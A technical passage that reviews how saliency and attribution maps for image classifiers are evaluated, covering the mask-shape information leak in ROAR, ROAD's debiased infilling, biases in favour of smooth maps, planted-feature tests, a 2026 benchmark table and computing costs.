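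The class information in the altered image, I(C;x′), largely determines how accurate the retrained network can become. It equals I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′), where C is the class, x′ is the altered image and M is the mask of removed pixels. The test is meant to measure the first term, which is the class information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the class information in the shape of the mask, and the third is the class information the mask would add beyond what the altered image already provides. If a program paints all removed pixels the same grey, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and nothing is subtracted to offset the information in the mask's shape.

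Suppose a network must tell whether an object is in the left or right half of a picture, and both are equally likely. If the map is correct, the test erases the half with the object. The remaining half contains no information about the class, but the position of the grey area carries 1 bit, so the retrained network is always right and the correct map gets the worst possible result. If the program filled the hole so well that nobody could detect it, the last term would also be 1 bit, the total would be zero and the map would score well, as it should.

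Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. They used CIFAR-10 and masks from variants of integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with the best masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete images.

In Zhang and colleagues' ROAR test on the same dataset, accuracy for integrated gradients may also have stayed high because the shape of the holes revealed the class. They instead interpreted the steady accuracy as a sign that the method doesn't find important pixels.

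### ROAD

Rong and colleagues propose a fix called Remove and Debias (ROAD), which fills holes less conspicuously. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact averages.

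They ranked eight variants of integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation and compared the rankings from different versions of the test.

| Comparison of two rankings | Rank correlation, fixed colour | Rank correlation, ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores removed first or last, with retraining | −0.09 | 0.59 |
| Highest scores removed first or last, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.54 |
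| With or without retraining, highest scores first | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| With or without retraining, lowest scores first | 0.05 | 0.95 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the order of removal alone could reverse a conclusion. Among four variants of integrated gradients, the SmoothGrad variant ranked worst when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and best when the lowest-scoring were removed first. With retraining and ROAD's method of filling pixels, it ranked best in both orders. Retraining hardly changes the ranking when pixels are filled this way, so ROAD omits it, which cuts the time to evaluate one attribution method from about 100 minutes to 42 seconds.

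Two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong, and a correlation of 0.59 still allows many reversals. ROAD's filling may also work less well for information bottlenecks. IBA's maps consist of compact regions, so removing the top 20% of pixels could erase an entire dog. Filling the gap with an average of distant neighbours would leave a smooth patch that a network could probably recognise. Rong and colleagues tested no information-based method, so the effect of the leak on IBA's ranking is unknown.

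### Unfamiliar inputs and smooth maps

Schulz's team did not retrain the network for their tests, so it could not learn to infer the class from the pattern of missing tiles. But it had also not been trained on photographs with missing tiles, so their unnatural look may have caused some of the fall in probability. The replacement colour also matters. Zhang and colleagues used a blurred image for the insertion test because pixels inserted on a black background had a stronger adversarial effect.

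Smooth maps can score better in these tests because deleting a connected region removes an object more thoroughly than deleting the same number of scattered pixels, whose neighbours still show what was there. Zhang and colleagues suspected this was why Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation beat InputIBA in ROAR. When they blurred InputIBA's maps and reran the test, the difference disappeared. Blurring adds no information about the network, so part of a good score can come from the map's smoothness. IBA's maps are also smooth, because it blurs its mask and enlarges a coarse grid. A fairer comparison would first bring all maps to the same resolution.

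IBA also has an advantage that is harder to remove. It searches for information sufficient to preserve the prediction, and both the insertion test and the removal of low-scoring tiles favor methods that find such information. A good result confirms that the search worked, but a method designed to find everything the network uses, including duplicate information, would score lower.

### Planting the answer

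Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by building a task whose relevant feature they know. They might add a coloured square to each picture, let its colour determine the label and train a network until it is almost always right. If the rest of the picture contains no information about the label, the network must be using the square. Yona and Greenfeld use this design, adding shapes to images of digits, but they show no maps from an information-based method.

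In 2022, Sukrut Rao, Moritz Böhle and Bernt Schiele arranged several photographs in a grid and restricted the network's connections so that the output for a class could receive signals from only one of them. Any nonzero score on the other photographs is therefore wrong. Plain gradients pass this test because the derivative for a disconnected pixel is zero. IBA should nearly pass as well, because noise in a disconnected region doesn't change the class output, so the search removes the information there. Grad-CAM can fail because it gives a channel the same weight at every position in the grid. The test can reveal definite errors, but it can't rank methods that avoid them.

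Planted features become ambiguous when there are two of them. If every picture contains two squares of the same colour, the designer knows that either is sufficient but doesn't know which one the network uses. IBA may keep only one, which would count as a mistake in a test that requires both.

### A benchmark from 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares gradients, LRP and related methods more carefully. It uses pixel-accurate outlines of objects instead of rectangles. The researchers tuned every method that has adjustable settings on separate validation images, trying 2,021 configurations in total. The table shows some results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 565 test images, with each method's settings chosen for localisation. Pixel flipping removes pixels in order of score and measures the network's output over the first 20% removed, so lower is better.

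| Method | Relevance inside the outline | Pixel flipping | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 samples | 0.517 | 7.02 | 1.12 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.10 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 7.50 | 6.71 |
| Routing Game | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.17 |

The Routing Game, the paper's own variant of LRP, is the best at placing relevance on the object but worse than SmoothGrad and both other LRP variants at pixel flipping. Choosing its settings for pixel flipping instead improves that result only to 6.78. A lead in localisation, such as IBA's in the bounding-box test, is therefore not evidence that a method is better at identifying the pixels the prediction depends on.

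Tuning raised the Routing Game's localisation score from 0.509 at its default settings to 0.711. The bounding-box test uses a different scale, but this gain of 0.202 suggests that IBA's lead of 0.152 over untuned rivals in that test could shrink considerably if they were tuned too.

The measure can also favour maps that give every pixel in an image segment the same score. KernelSHAP produces such maps, and it came first with 0.961 in another localisation test, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The test counts a hit if any pixel in the top-scoring segment lies on the object. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from that segment, KernelSHAP no longer came first.

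The main comparison includes no information-based method, although it covers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the two networks on which Schulz and colleagues tested IBA. It is therefore unknown whether IBA would still lead in localisation if competing methods were tuned and results were scored against exact outlines, or how it would compare with newer LRP rules on a vision transformer. *TIB* (2026) does compare bottlenecks with gradient methods, but the method's inventors ran that comparison, and they used networks that match images with captions.

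### Computing cost

A plain gradient needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. LRP takes slightly more computation. Integrated gradients usually takes 50 steps in Zhang and colleagues' setup. IBA runs the network on 100 noisy copies. Occlusion with 8 × 8 patches needs 784 forward passes for a 224 × 224 image.

At the speeds in the table above, processing ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about 17 minutes with plain gradients, 83 minutes with AttnLRP and 16 hours with SmoothGrad. IBA would take about 31 hours if each of its 100 copies took as long as a SmoothGrad sample, but it may be faster because its backward pass stops at the bottleneck layer. InputIBA, at 24 seconds per image, would take about two weeks. These estimates are rough because the timings come from different networks and graphics cards.

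The Readout Bottleneck is much faster once trained, but training it for ten passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images means processing 12.8 million examples. The Per-Sample Bottleneck processes the same number to produce 128,000 maps. For fewer than roughly that many maps, training the Readout Bottleneck takes more computation than it saves.
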